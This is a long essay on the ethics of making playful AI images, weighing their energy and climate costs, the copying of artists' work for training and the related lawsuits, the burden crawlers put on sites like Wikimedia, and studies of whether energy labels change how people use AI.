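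Heutel and Kelleher also survey the objections. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson denies that what people will pay as consumers should determine how a society treats nature. Michael Sandel distinguishes a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is just a price, and he worries that a pollution fee lets rich people buy their way out of a shared duty. R Street Institute's *The moral case for fossil fuel taxes* quotes and disputes a similar complaint from the commentator Oren Cass, that paying a carbon tax "buys legal, economic and moral permission" to pollute. A price may also weaken people's conscience. When a childcare centre began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

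Heutel and Kelleher suggest that Sandel's objection is much weaker if the overall policy is effective and fair. The evidence about conscience is mixed, since a small fine made people more public-spirited in one experiment.

Inequality is a harder problem for a carbon tax, because very rich people can pay almost anything. The philosopher Corvino considers banning some of their luxury emissions as well as taxing carbon. He cites data showing that the richest 0.1% of people each emit 77 times the average per person needed in 2030 to keep warming below 1.5°C. This is a good objection to relying on a tax to restrain people with private jets, but it matters much less for memes, since almost anyone who can use an image generator could afford the tax on a picture. Shue's farmer would need protection from higher fuel prices, but a rebate could provide it without restricting caricatures.

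### When nobody charges for the harm

Carbon pricing covered just over 40% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2021, according to an OECD estimate that Heutel and Kelleher cite, and many of those prices may have been lower than the damage the emissions caused. Slow Boring describes carbon pricing as "deader than the dodo" among policy experts. Many users therefore can't claim they have already paid for the harm. A user of a free tool also pays nothing for her fiftieth attempt, even if she wouldn't have paid a fifth of a cent for it.

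She could ask herself whether she would still go ahead if she had to pay. Most people would probably spend 0.2 cents on a picture they wanted, but fewer would spend 21 cents on a clip they expected to forget by the evening. This test would make her more careful, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

Offsetting involves a real payment, and Broome thinks it can fulfil a person's duty. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) disagrees, arguing that emitting and then offsetting never has quite the same result as not emitting, and that the net result isn't all that matters. On that view, people should offset their emissions, but avoiding them is better. For 11 grams, the practical difference between offsetting and avoiding is tiny.

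Without a price, people also use cruder ways to limit the harm. Public opposition cancelled or delayed $64 billion worth of data-centre projects over two years, according to Data Center Watch, a research group cited in a Taipei Times opinion column (2025). Blocking a data centre affects medical research and joke videos alike, so it does not distinguish between purposes either.

An earlier dispute over Bitcoin suggests a more precise test. The blog Moneyness (2022) argued that Bitcoin miners should get no credit for running on renewable power, because other industries could have used it. The blogger thought mining was not the best use of that power, since Bitcoin's owners mostly value its price swings, and a volatile asset doesn't need huge amounts of electricity. The blogger accepted that people want to gamble and objected only to a wasteful way of doing it. The same objection would apply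 equally to a video clip whose joke would work just as well as a still picture.

### What a joke is worth

Some philosophers treat play as part of a good life in its own right. Martha Nussbaum includes being able to laugh and play in her list of central human capabilities, which she thinks a just society should enable everyone to have. So something done only for fun can still be worthwhile, although the benefits Burkett reports for gaming may not carry over to a picture that takes five minutes to make.

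Friends value a picture largely for how personal it is, and no template shows the tent that collapsed on last summer's camping trip. But a friend may value a clumsy drawing more than an AI-generated picture because someone took trouble over it.

Political satire shows why it is risky to judge a request by how silly it looks. A picture of a prime minister as a medieval king takes the same electricity as a similar picture of somebody's boss, but it may be a serious criticism of how he governs. A government with the power to block frivolous pictures could also use it to block satire. Satire doesn't depend on AI, since people can also mock a government with a captioned meme template, but officials should still be cautious about ranking jokes by their worth.

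Image generators also help people who cannot draw, including people whose disability makes it hard to hold a pen. A commissioned illustration costs around $200, which is far too much for a joke. The benefit is greatest for someone who has a particular picture in mind and no other way to make it, and small for someone who would have been as happy with a template.

Masley (2025) recommends considering both total energy and the value people get per unit of energy when deciding what to cut. A picture that makes ten friends laugh provides a lot of value for the energy it uses, but the 40 versions rejected along the way provide little unless making them was part of the fun.

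### Who decides what is frivolous?

AI companies encourage trivial use. Davis describes an advertisement for Google's Gemini in which someone asks how to tell whether food is spicy without tasting it, and the assistant suggests smelling it. He doubts that anyone needs a state-of-the-art model for that.

Opinions differ much more about other uses, and even one person's judgements can be hard to reconcile. In *Why My Students Shouldn’t Use AI* (2025), Burkett called much AI use "entirely frivolous" on environmental grounds, giving as examples planning travel, which 38% of people had used AI for, and drafting social media posts, which 25% had. Three months later, he suggested that gaming might be a vital need for some people. Yet an hour on a console uses hundreds of times as much electricity as a typical text prompt, and planning a family holiday isn't obviously more frivolous than playing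 a game. He could reply that a search engine answers many of the same questions with less energy. Besides the energy use, he objects that AI models use other people's work without credit and that students who rely on them stop thinking for themselves.

Dislike of AI may also influence the label. Ritchie believes that many people judge others for using ChatGPT because of its perceived environmental impact, which she considers too small to worry about. The Breakthrough Institute's *If Gaming Is an Environmental Nightmare, Then So Is Hiking* similarly argues that critics exaggerate the emissions from video games. Slow Boring suggests that some people committed to climate targets may call AI useless to avoid an awkward choice between asking people to give up something valuable and accepting more warming. None of this is direct evidence of a particular critic's motives.

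One way to check whether a critic objects to the energy use is to change the energy and keep the picture the same. The most efficient open model uses only 0.34 Wh on the user's own computer to make four versions of a caricature. A critic who still calls that a waste of electricity is probably objecting to something else, and he may have good reasons, since a picture can be ugly or exploit other people's work. If his objection fades at 0.34 Wh and returns at the 2,900 Wh of the most demanding clip, he is concerned about the energy use.

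### Criteria for a whole AI system

A broader proposal comes from van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask when environmental impact makes it wrong to develop an AI system. They don't think that harm alone settles the matter, just as exhaust fumes don't make all driving wrong. Drawing on research into environmental justice, they propose that developing a system is just if:

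- its benefits outweigh its environmental impact,
- it does as much as possible for the people who are worst off,
- it promotes, or at least does not violate, a minimum level of well-being,
- everyone it affects has a voice in the decision,
- the groups it affects most have significant influence on the outcome,
- the values built into the system and the decision treat everyone as a full partner in social life, and
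- those values support people's self-respect and confidence.

They want animals, ecosystems and future generations to count as well, with people speaking on their behalf where necessary.

Pleasure counts as a benefit, but van Uffelen and colleagues leave open how to weigh a hobbyist's enjoyment of ChatGPT against environmental damage. They suggest describing benefits in terms of human capabilities or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The choice matters for a joke generator because Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes play, while the UN's goals do not. They also argue that designing something for entertainment that harms the environment implicitly devalues nature.

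On a strict reading, most consumer products would fail the second criterion along with image generators, because few companies could show that a game, a film or a phone does as much as possible for the world's poorest people.

Van Uffelen and colleagues expect critics to say that renewable power solves the problem, that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular system, and that the criteria are vague. They reply that data centres also use water and materials, and may take clean power that nearby communities could have used. They consider rough estimates of harm good enough for ethical reflection. They accept that the criteria are vague but see some openness as a strength, because they want guidelines to prompt discussion, not serve as a checklist. This openness is reasonable for a first proposal, but it means two developers could apply the same criteria and reach opposite conclusions.

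The criteria also apply to developing a system, not to using it once. A general image generator serves designers and teachers as well as people making memes, so it could meet or fail the criteria for reasons unrelated to any one caricature. The criteria would be more informative for a company planning an app only for joke videos, because the company would have to justify the app's whole environmental impact mainly by the fun people had with it.

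## Does it matter whose work the model was trained on?

The origin of the training data can count against a model even if its pictures use almost no electricity. Developers trained many image generators on billions of pictures copied from the web without permission. American courts have not settled whether that is legal, and a ruling would not settle whether it is fair. Someone who occasionally makes a free caricature probably takes no income from any artist. A better objection is that she gives a little support to a company that may still be copying pictures without permission.

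### How a picture gets into a model

Stable Diffusion is the best-documented case, because its developers named the dataset they used. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION's software found the images in those pages and paired each one with its alt text, the short description a website supplies for blind readers and search engines. LAION then used a model called CLIP to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded the pairs with low scores. LAION-5B, released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion pairs, about 2.3 billion of them in English.

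LAION publishes only the web addresses and descriptions of pictures, so each developer has to download the pictures themselves from the original sites. During training, the developer's software adds noise to a picture, the model predicts that noise, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to improve the next prediction slightly.

Nobody in this chain asked the artists for permission. In August 2022 the bloggers Andy Baio and Simon Willison examined 12 million of the pictures. Nearly half came from just 100 websites, and more than a million came from Pinterest, where people often post other people's pictures. The most common artist was Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, with 9,268 pictures. Only three of the 25 most common artists were still alive.

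People might have wanted a say in more than copyright. In 2022 a Californian artist found photographs in LAION's dataset that her doctor had taken for her medical file. A year later the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it, and LAION withdrew the dataset until it had removed them.

Commercial services disclose less. David Holz of Midjourney told Forbes in 2022 that his company's data was "just a big scrape of the internet" and that it had not sought artists' consent. OpenAI has published no list of the pictures used to train ChatGPT's image generator, so the people who posted caricatures could not have checked whose work it learned from.

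### Copying, reproducing and imitating

A developer copies a work by downloading it for training. A model reproduces a work if its output closely matches a particular picture. It imitates a style if it borrows an artist's palette, line or typical subjects without reproducing any one picture. Copying and reproduction need permission or a legal exception, but copyright does not protect a style.

Image models can reproduce pictures from their training data, but they rarely do. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues picked the 350,000 most heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 500 images from each picture's caption and found near-copies of 109 of the originals, about three in 10,000. Heavily duplicated pictures are the most likely to be memorised, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be far lower.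 A picture of somebody's boss as a medieval king is unlikely to match any artist's work, but a picture of Darth Vader is riskier because the web is full of pictures of him and copyright can protect a character even in a new pose.

Artists are often most upset by imitation of their style, for which they have the least legal protection. By September 2022, according to MIT Technology Review, people had used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts. He worried that a search for his name would soon bring up mostly pictures he hadn't made. That would harm his reputation and his ability to find clients even if each picture were entirely new. Users can avoid contributing to this harm by leaving living artists' names out of their prompts.

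### The law in December 2026

The main American rulings concern text. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for the AI company on training in cases about language models trained on books. Both relied on fair use, an American exception to copyright that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on the copy's purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in that case.

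In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because the model turned them into something very different. He ruled separately that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a little over $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It compensates authors and publishers for piracy, so illustrators whose pictures came from ordinary websites get nothing from it.

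In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing material.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reached the opposite result on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair,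 because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. This was the first American appeals ruling on AI training (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

It is uncertain how far the ROSS ruling reaches. ROSS's engine only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court pointed out that it was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Artists can argue that an image generator competes with them, as ROSS competed with Westlaw, but developers can reply that their models make new pictures. The ruling also doesn't bind the Californian courts hearing the main image cases.

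Judge Sidney Stein in New York will soon consider the same question for OpenAI's language models. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

### The image cases

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and other artists sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in one of the first cases, *Andersen v. Stability AI*. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed because he found them plausible, without deciding whether they were right. In July 2026, a car-photography company, Evox, sued Stability AI and two other firms over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K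 Car Pics, Suit Says*.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. They object both to the training and to outputs that show characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. The parties are still gathering evidence. In September 2026 a judge approved a plan that requires Midjourney to copy all the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and for its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), a named person must also swear that the company has left nothing out.

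The studios also accuse Midjourney of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. Here, that would be the user who asked for Darth Vader. Midjourney wants the court to dismiss this claim under a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed such liability for internet providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Neither side's argument concerns a caricature of somebody's boss.

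Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain and largely lost in November 2025. During the trial it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected its remaining copyright argument, that the Stable Diffusion model was itself an "infringing copy". She described the model's parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, she accepted that the developers had copied Getty's pictures while developing the model but considered this irrelevant to what the finished model contained. Getty won a narrow trade mark point about outputs that showed its watermarks. In 2026 it took the question of what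 counts as an infringing copy to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports.

A week after the British ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs, because they could repeat the lyrics almost word for word from simple prompts. That evidence helps reconcile the two rulings. An adviser to the European Union's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

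### Legal and fair are different questions

Several of these rulings depended on points that make no moral difference. Getty's training claim failed because of where the copying took place, but an illustrator in Leeds has the same grievance whether a company copied her drawings onto a server in Britain or in America. Alsup also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. An author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand earned nothing from that sale and never agreed to the scanning. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because of the evidence their lawyers offered, which doesn't show whether Meta treated them fairly.

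Breaking copyright law also doesn't prove serious wrongdoing. Bowman finds it strange to hear the copyright argument from people who watch pirated films, and he asks why anyone should hold a monopoly on a work for 70 years after its author's death. He has a point about consistency, but an artist can want to be asked, credited or paid for a drawing she made last year without defending such a long monopoly. Bowman also maintains that reproducing copyrighted material is a violation but downloading it is not. However, a download makes a copy, and Anthropic's settlement was over downloaded copies.

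Common practice doesn't settle the question either. Moon (2026) reports in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney has asked the court to make the studios disclose more about their own use of AI. According to Sizov (2026), the company argues that if the studios train models on unlicensed material in private, this shows an industry custom. Such evidence might embarrass Disney, but it would not show that Karla Ortiz had consented to the use of her work for training.

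AI companies' main moral defence is that their models learn from pictures as people do. Art students copy old masters and absorb the styles of living illustrators without paying for it. Training is also not theft if theft means taking something away, since the artist still has her picture. Alsup compared complaints about training to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria found that comparison unhelpful, because teaching a child to write does not create a product that millions of people can use to produce competing work.

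Chhabria has the stronger argument. The analogy shows that learning from published work without permission isn't always wrong, but we tolerate it in students partly because each one learns slowly and then has to work for a living alongside everyone else. A company that copies two billion pictures and sells the resulting skill by subscription changes artists' prospects in a way no student could. It is harder to say whether the company owes artists a veto or only a share of the money, and artists themselves disagree.

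### How might a user share in the wrong?

Suppose a developer wronged artists by taking their pictures to train a model. The user did not take anything, so a critic has to show how she is connected to that wrong.

One possible link is that she benefits. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong they merely profited from. If a thief plants stolen bulbs in my garden by mistake, I shouldn't simply enjoy the flowers once I know whose they are. The usual reply is that the wrong is over, and that deleting a caricature gives nothing back to anyone. Christian Barry and David Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016) that an innocent beneficiary has special duties to the victims only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. By that test, keeping the bulbs sustains the harm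 because the owner still lacks them, but keeping a caricature doesn't, because no artist would be better off if she deleted it.

Supporting the wrongdoer is a stronger link because it concerns what happens next. Midjourney has needed training data for five generations of its image model, so its use of data is a repeated practice, not a single event in 2022. Subscriptions help pay for the next version. A free user gives less support, and someone who runs an old open model on her own computer gives almost none. The support also goes to a company that could change its methods. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want only to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to close it.

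Generative AI also harms artists' livelihoods. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that image-creation job posts on a large freelancing website fell by 17% after image generators appeared. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The survey result depends on who chose to answer and why they believed they had lost work, but the fall in job posts is consistent with it.

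Most of the caricatures replaced no sale, since hardly anyone who joined the trend would otherwise have paid $200 for an illustration. But a lost commission is so much larger than the climate damage from a picture that even a remote chance of one matters in comparison. If each picture had a one in 100,000 chance of replacing a $200 commission, artists would lose an average of 0.2 cents per picture, which equals the high estimate of the climate damage from a kept picture. If one picture in 1,000 replaced a commission, the average loss would be 20 cents.

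That loss isn't necessarily wrong, because a cheaper cartoonist would take the same $200 from the artist, and the customer saves whatever the artist loses. It becomes unjust if the tool competes with artists by using their own work without permission. Still, the calculation shows that substitution affects the two tests in opposite ways. When a picture replaces three hours of drawing, it saves electricity but an illustrator loses her fee, while a picture that replaces nothing uses extra electricity without taking income from any illustrator.

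### Memes never asked permission either

People have long made memes from other people's pictures. The "distracted boyfriend" meme, in which a man turns to stare at a passing woman, uses a stock photograph by Antonio Guillem, and very few of the people who captioned it paid for a licence. British law has allowed fair use of a work for "caricature, parody or pastiche" since 2014, and many other countries make some allowance for jokes.

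A critic can reply that a captioned photograph leaves the original visible, so viewers can trace it and its maker may gain from the attention. In a generated picture, viewers can't see the thousands of works that helped shape it. People who caption photographs are also usually amateurs with nothing to sell, while the company behind an image generator runs it as a business.

These differences count against the company more than the user. Someone who captions a film still copies far more of one identifiable work than someone who generates a picture of her boss in a crown. Using the template usually takes less energy, but it isn't clearly better on consent. Anyone who objects to the generated picture only because nobody asked the artists should also be uneasy about the film still.

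### Models trained with permission

Some developers have tried to avoid the problem. Adobe says it trained Firefly, its image generator, on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright has expired. Getty and the chip maker Nvidia built a generator trained on Getty's library, and the Israeli company Bria licenses pictures from several agencies. The American company Moonvalley released a video generator, Marey, in 2025 and says it was trained only on footage the company owned or had licensed.

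A customer can't inspect any of these datasets. Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its view that training was fair use, founded Fairly Trained in 2024 to certify models that use no copyrighted work without a licence. To qualify, all the training data must fall into one of these groups:

- material the developer uses under a contract with someone who holds the rights,
- material under an open licence that permits the use,
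- material in the public domain worldwide,
- material the developer owns.

The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of what it used. Bria was among the first nine companies certified, most of which make music.

Such a certificate covers only permission from whoever holds the rights, which may be an agency rather than the photographer. It doesn't require a particular level of pay, and it doesn't cover electricity, water or what users do with the model.

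Firefly shows why the difference between agency and artist matters. Many of its contributors had uploaded pictures to Adobe's library years before Firefly existed, under terms that Adobe reads as allowing training. Some objected that they had never knowingly agreed to this and could not opt out, although Adobe paid them a bonus. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated images that people had sold through the stock library, including some made with Midjourney. Someone who chose Firefly to avoid Midjourney's training data would therefore not have avoided it entirely.

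Open models have a similar problem. For *CommonCanvas* (2023), Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained image generators on about 70 million photographs that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences. People who compared the pictures rated the larger model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more data. But most of the photographs had no useful captions, so the team generated them with BLIP-2, a model trained largely on LAION pictures. The generators were therefore trained only on licensed pictures, but with captions from a model trained on unlicensed ones. Most people would probably consider that a large improvement, though not a complete solution.

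### Low or high energy, with or without permission

Making ten pictures uses about ten times as much electricity as making one, but the developer copied the training data before anyone made a picture. More efficient chips and clean power don't help the people whose work is in the dataset. Only permission, payment or a new model trained on different data could help them.

One way to compare the two is to put a price on the missing licences. In 2024 the stock-image company Freepik told Reuters that it was licensing most of its archive to AI developers for two to four cents a picture. At that rate, the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B would have cost $46 million to $92 million. That is 31 to 61 cents per image if spread over the 150 million images that one Stable Diffusion website made in a year. Spread over 15 billion images, it is 0.3 to 0.6 cents each, which is more than the 0.2 cents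 of climate damage from a kept picture. As with training energy, each picture's share falls as people make more pictures, but the total owed to the artists stays the same. This estimate uses the price one agency accepted, and some artists would refuse at any price.

The table uses two energy figures from the running example: 0.34 Wh for four versions of a picture generated on the user's own computer, and 2,900 Wh for four attempts at a clip with the most demanding video model.

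| | Permission for the data | No permission |
|---|---|---|
| **0.34 Wh** | Little to object to on either test | Passes on energy; the complaint about data remains |
| **2,900 Wh** | Passes on data; the energy adds up with regular use | Each complaint stands without the other |

With a low-energy licensed model, the main question left is whether the licence was fair to the artists.

A small open model trained on scraped pictures easily passes the energy test. The artists' complaint still applies, but someone who runs the model on her own computer is only weakly connected to it. If she moved to a paid service with an equally efficient model, she would use almost the same amount of energy, but her payments would support the developer.

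A video model trained on licensed work might satisfy every artist involved, but someone who used it to make a 2,900 Wh clip every day would still do about $77 of climate damage in a year.

A developer might buy clean power and advertise its service as responsible without addressing artists' objections to the use of their work in training, or it might sign licences with every agency and still burn gas for electricity. People who argue about AI memes often switch from one complaint to the other when the first is challenged, and a company can similarly point to progress on one when it is criticised over the other.

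Low stakes also matter differently in the two tests. In the energy test, a good laugh can outweigh a fifth of a cent of harm. But if a picture supported the exploitation of artists, a laugh would be a poor excuse, and a user who could make the joke another way would lose very little by doing so. It is therefore reasonable to choose a licensed tool when one is available at a similar price. An occasional free caricature still isn't seriously wrong, because it gives so little support to the exploitation.

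### When collecting data uses other people's electricity

Gathering data takes energy too, and some of the burden falls on the websites that developers copy from. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025) that the bandwidth used to download pictures, video and other media from Wikimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of this growth to crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

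Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, where they are cheap to serve. Readers tend to want the same pages at the same time, but crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that cost more to serve because only the core data centres hold them.

Crawler traffic also leaves less capacity for human readers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. Many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the site's normal network traffic. Wikimedia could normally have handled this, but crawlers had already raised its baseline traffic, and some pages loaded slowly for about an hour.

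None of this depends on copyright. A developer could train a model entirely on Wikimedia's openly licensed pictures, satisfy every licence and still leave donors to pay for the servers. The Wikimedia Foundation wrote that "our content is free, our infrastructure is not". LAION's method can add to hosts' costs because each developer who uses its list has to download the pictures from the original hosts again. Sharing one copy of the pictures would spare those hosts the repeated downloads, but distributing the pictures themselves raises the copyright question more directly.

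Repairing a dataset also takes electricity, because the developer has to retrain the model. Repeating the three training runs behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion would use about 61,700 kWh and emit 24 tonnes of CO2 on the average American grid, at a climate cost of about $4,500. That is a small cost for honouring the artists' wishes in an older image model. Retraining the largest current models would take far more electricity, which gives developers a good reason to ask artists before training.

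## Who applies the test in practice, and does it change anything?

About seven in ten Americans worry about AI's environmental impact, but there is little evidence that many of them make fewer pictures as a result. In small experiments, people often chose a lower-energy chatbot when offered one, but mostly abandoned it when it was slow. The largest savings depend on what companies decide, such as which model answers a request and how many pictures it returns.

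### Many people worry, fewer cut back

AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. They were more concerned about AI than about cryptocurrency, meat or air travel. This makes little sense as a ranking of personal footprints, since one flight to Europe emits as much as generating about 250,000 AI pictures, but respondents may have been thinking about the industry's growth. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, which discusses the same poll, puts the gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans at 13 points, the smallest for any industry it covered.

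In March 2026, a Gallup poll on AI data centres found that 46% of respondents worried a great deal about the environmental impact and 24% a fair amount (Gallup, 2026). Among Democrats, 56% worried a great deal, compared with 27% of Republicans. In the same poll, 71% opposed the data centres themselves. A January survey of 8,512 American adults, reported by TechSpot, found that nearly 40% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, while many were unsure. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, dozens of people mentioned water or electricity in answers to open questions, and they were disproportionately younger women.

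These polls measure worry about an industry. Evidence about what people do comes from studies of particular groups, mostly about AI use for work or study. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, the environment was a reason for not adopting AI in 25 answers, and one respondent would use it only when "desperate". A few of the teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) had cut back, including one who "pulled back" after seeing how much water AI used. *Where's the Line?* (2025) describes physics students who limited their use even where AI might have helped them. People who give up a useful tool would probably give up caricatures too, but none of these studies includes evidence on that.

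The evidence that people judge one another's use of AI is anecdotal. A science teacher in *Relief or displacement?* called herself perhaps the most vocal opponent of AI in her school and had told colleagues how much water the servers need. The complaints about the caricature trend show that some people object in public, but not how many users were put off by them.

### Labels, slow modes and running totals

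An energy label can change which chatbot people choose, at least in an experiment. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 British adults to pick one of two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw an energy label, like those on European fridges, that rated the five-star chatbot F and the three-star one B. Among participants who didn't see the label, 4.7% chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who did.

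Both chatbots secretly ran on the same model, but people who had picked the efficient one were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect: people expected worse answers and so perceived them as worse. That is plausible, but participants chose their own chatbot, so those who picked the efficient one may have been harsher judges. They did not send noticeably more prompts, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

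Participants had little to lose by choosing the three-star chatbot, because the session took about ten minutes and paid £1. Klesel and Messer expect labels to have a smaller effect in everyday use.

People seem less willing to wait. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 computing students a chatbot with a normal mode and five "eco modes", each slower and less carbon-intensive than the last. The eco modes all processed more requests together and assumed a cleaner electricity grid, and most also used fewer GPUs. Students used the mildest eco mode in about 45% of interactions and the slowest, which took ten times as long to produce each word, in under 5%. Students with strong environmental views were more willing to use the eco modes at first, but they also stopped once the delays became disruptive.

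A commercial service might not offer the same savings, because the normal mode in this study handled one request at a time, whereas busy services already process many together. The saving per question was also so small that the researchers displayed it as a yearly total, assuming 1,217 questions a year.

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, watched 11 people spend five days using a chatbot that offered three modes and showed an energy estimate with each reply. The participants sent 55.8% of their 278 prompts in the most efficient mode. The researchers estimated that the prompts used 165 Wh in total, 47% less than the 309 Wh they would have used if all had gone to the largest model. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many prompts would have gone to the largest model without the display. The saving comes to only 2.6 Wh per person per day, about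 as much as one kept picture at the middle estimate.

Simply showing people a footprint may do less. *GPTFootprint* (2025) reports on nine users who saw the impact of their ChatGPT queries. Together they sent 113 queries a week before the trial and 134 during it. The rise came from three users who had hardly used ChatGPT before, while the other six went from 112 to 110.

All four experiments tested text chatbots, so they do not show whether a label would lead anyone to make fewer caricatures. For images, *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support* tested a change to the tool itself that let people see a partly finished picture and reject it before the model had run all its steps. This used significantly less energy than finishing every picture, and making one picture at a time used less than making a batch. Participants were also keen to know the impact of what they did.

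In one session of *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?*, children played a farming game in which they could remove pests by clicking rapidly or have an AI do it. Using the AI harmed a shared lake, and as the lake's health declined, some children began to refuse the AI's help. Unlike in real life, they could watch the damage happen.

### "Is it really necessary to generate another image?"

The question comes from Kaveh Madani, who directs the United Nations University's institute for water, environment and health. When Pare asked him about AI's growing footprint in *Is it really necessary to generate another image?*, he advised people to use AI "only when it's absolutely necessary". Most memes would fail that test, as would most television.

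The institute's June 2026 report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), is milder. It advises users to pick the lightest tool that does the job and to use generative AI when it adds clear value. A joke that makes several friends laugh could meet that standard. In UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, Madani called the report "not a case against artificial intelligence". Its summary opens with a decorative picture made with ChatGPT, which would be hard to argue was necessary, and the caption gives the picture's estimated footprint as 2.9 Wh, 1.22 grams of CO2e and 28.6 millilitres of water.

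Durham University similarly advises its staff and students to consider whether a stock photo or a simple graphic would do before they generate a complex image for a presentation. It uses the same energy figure, 2.907 kWh per 1,000 images (about 2.9 Wh each), from *Power Hungry Processing*, the study behind the phone-charge headline. Newer medians for open models range from 0.086 to 4.08 Wh per image, so 2.9 Wh is still possible but towards the high end.

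Some of the comparisons built on these numbers are less reliable. Aczel and colleagues write that a typical image takes 60 times as much energy as a short text answer, but that is true only of a small language model that uses a few hundredths of a watt-hour per answer. By their own figure for a ChatGPT prompt, 0.42 Wh, an image takes about seven times as much. The 0.42 Wh figure looks reasonable, since it falls between the median and the average that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for large models. The water figure works out to almost ten litres per kilowatt-hour, over four times what López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate for American electricity. Aczel and colleagues use a world average, and countries that rely on hydropower raise it.

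Chatbots are usually compared with web searches, but the energy a search uses is itself uncertain. Durham puts it at 0.30 Wh, and by that estimate a ChatGPT query uses 40% more energy than a search. Patkar and colleagues put it at about 0.04 Wh, and by theirs a prompt uses nearly ten times more. They report that 88.3% of the 77 people they surveyed misjudged how much energy AI uses, but someone who had learned Durham's figures would have got the survey's question about search wrong.

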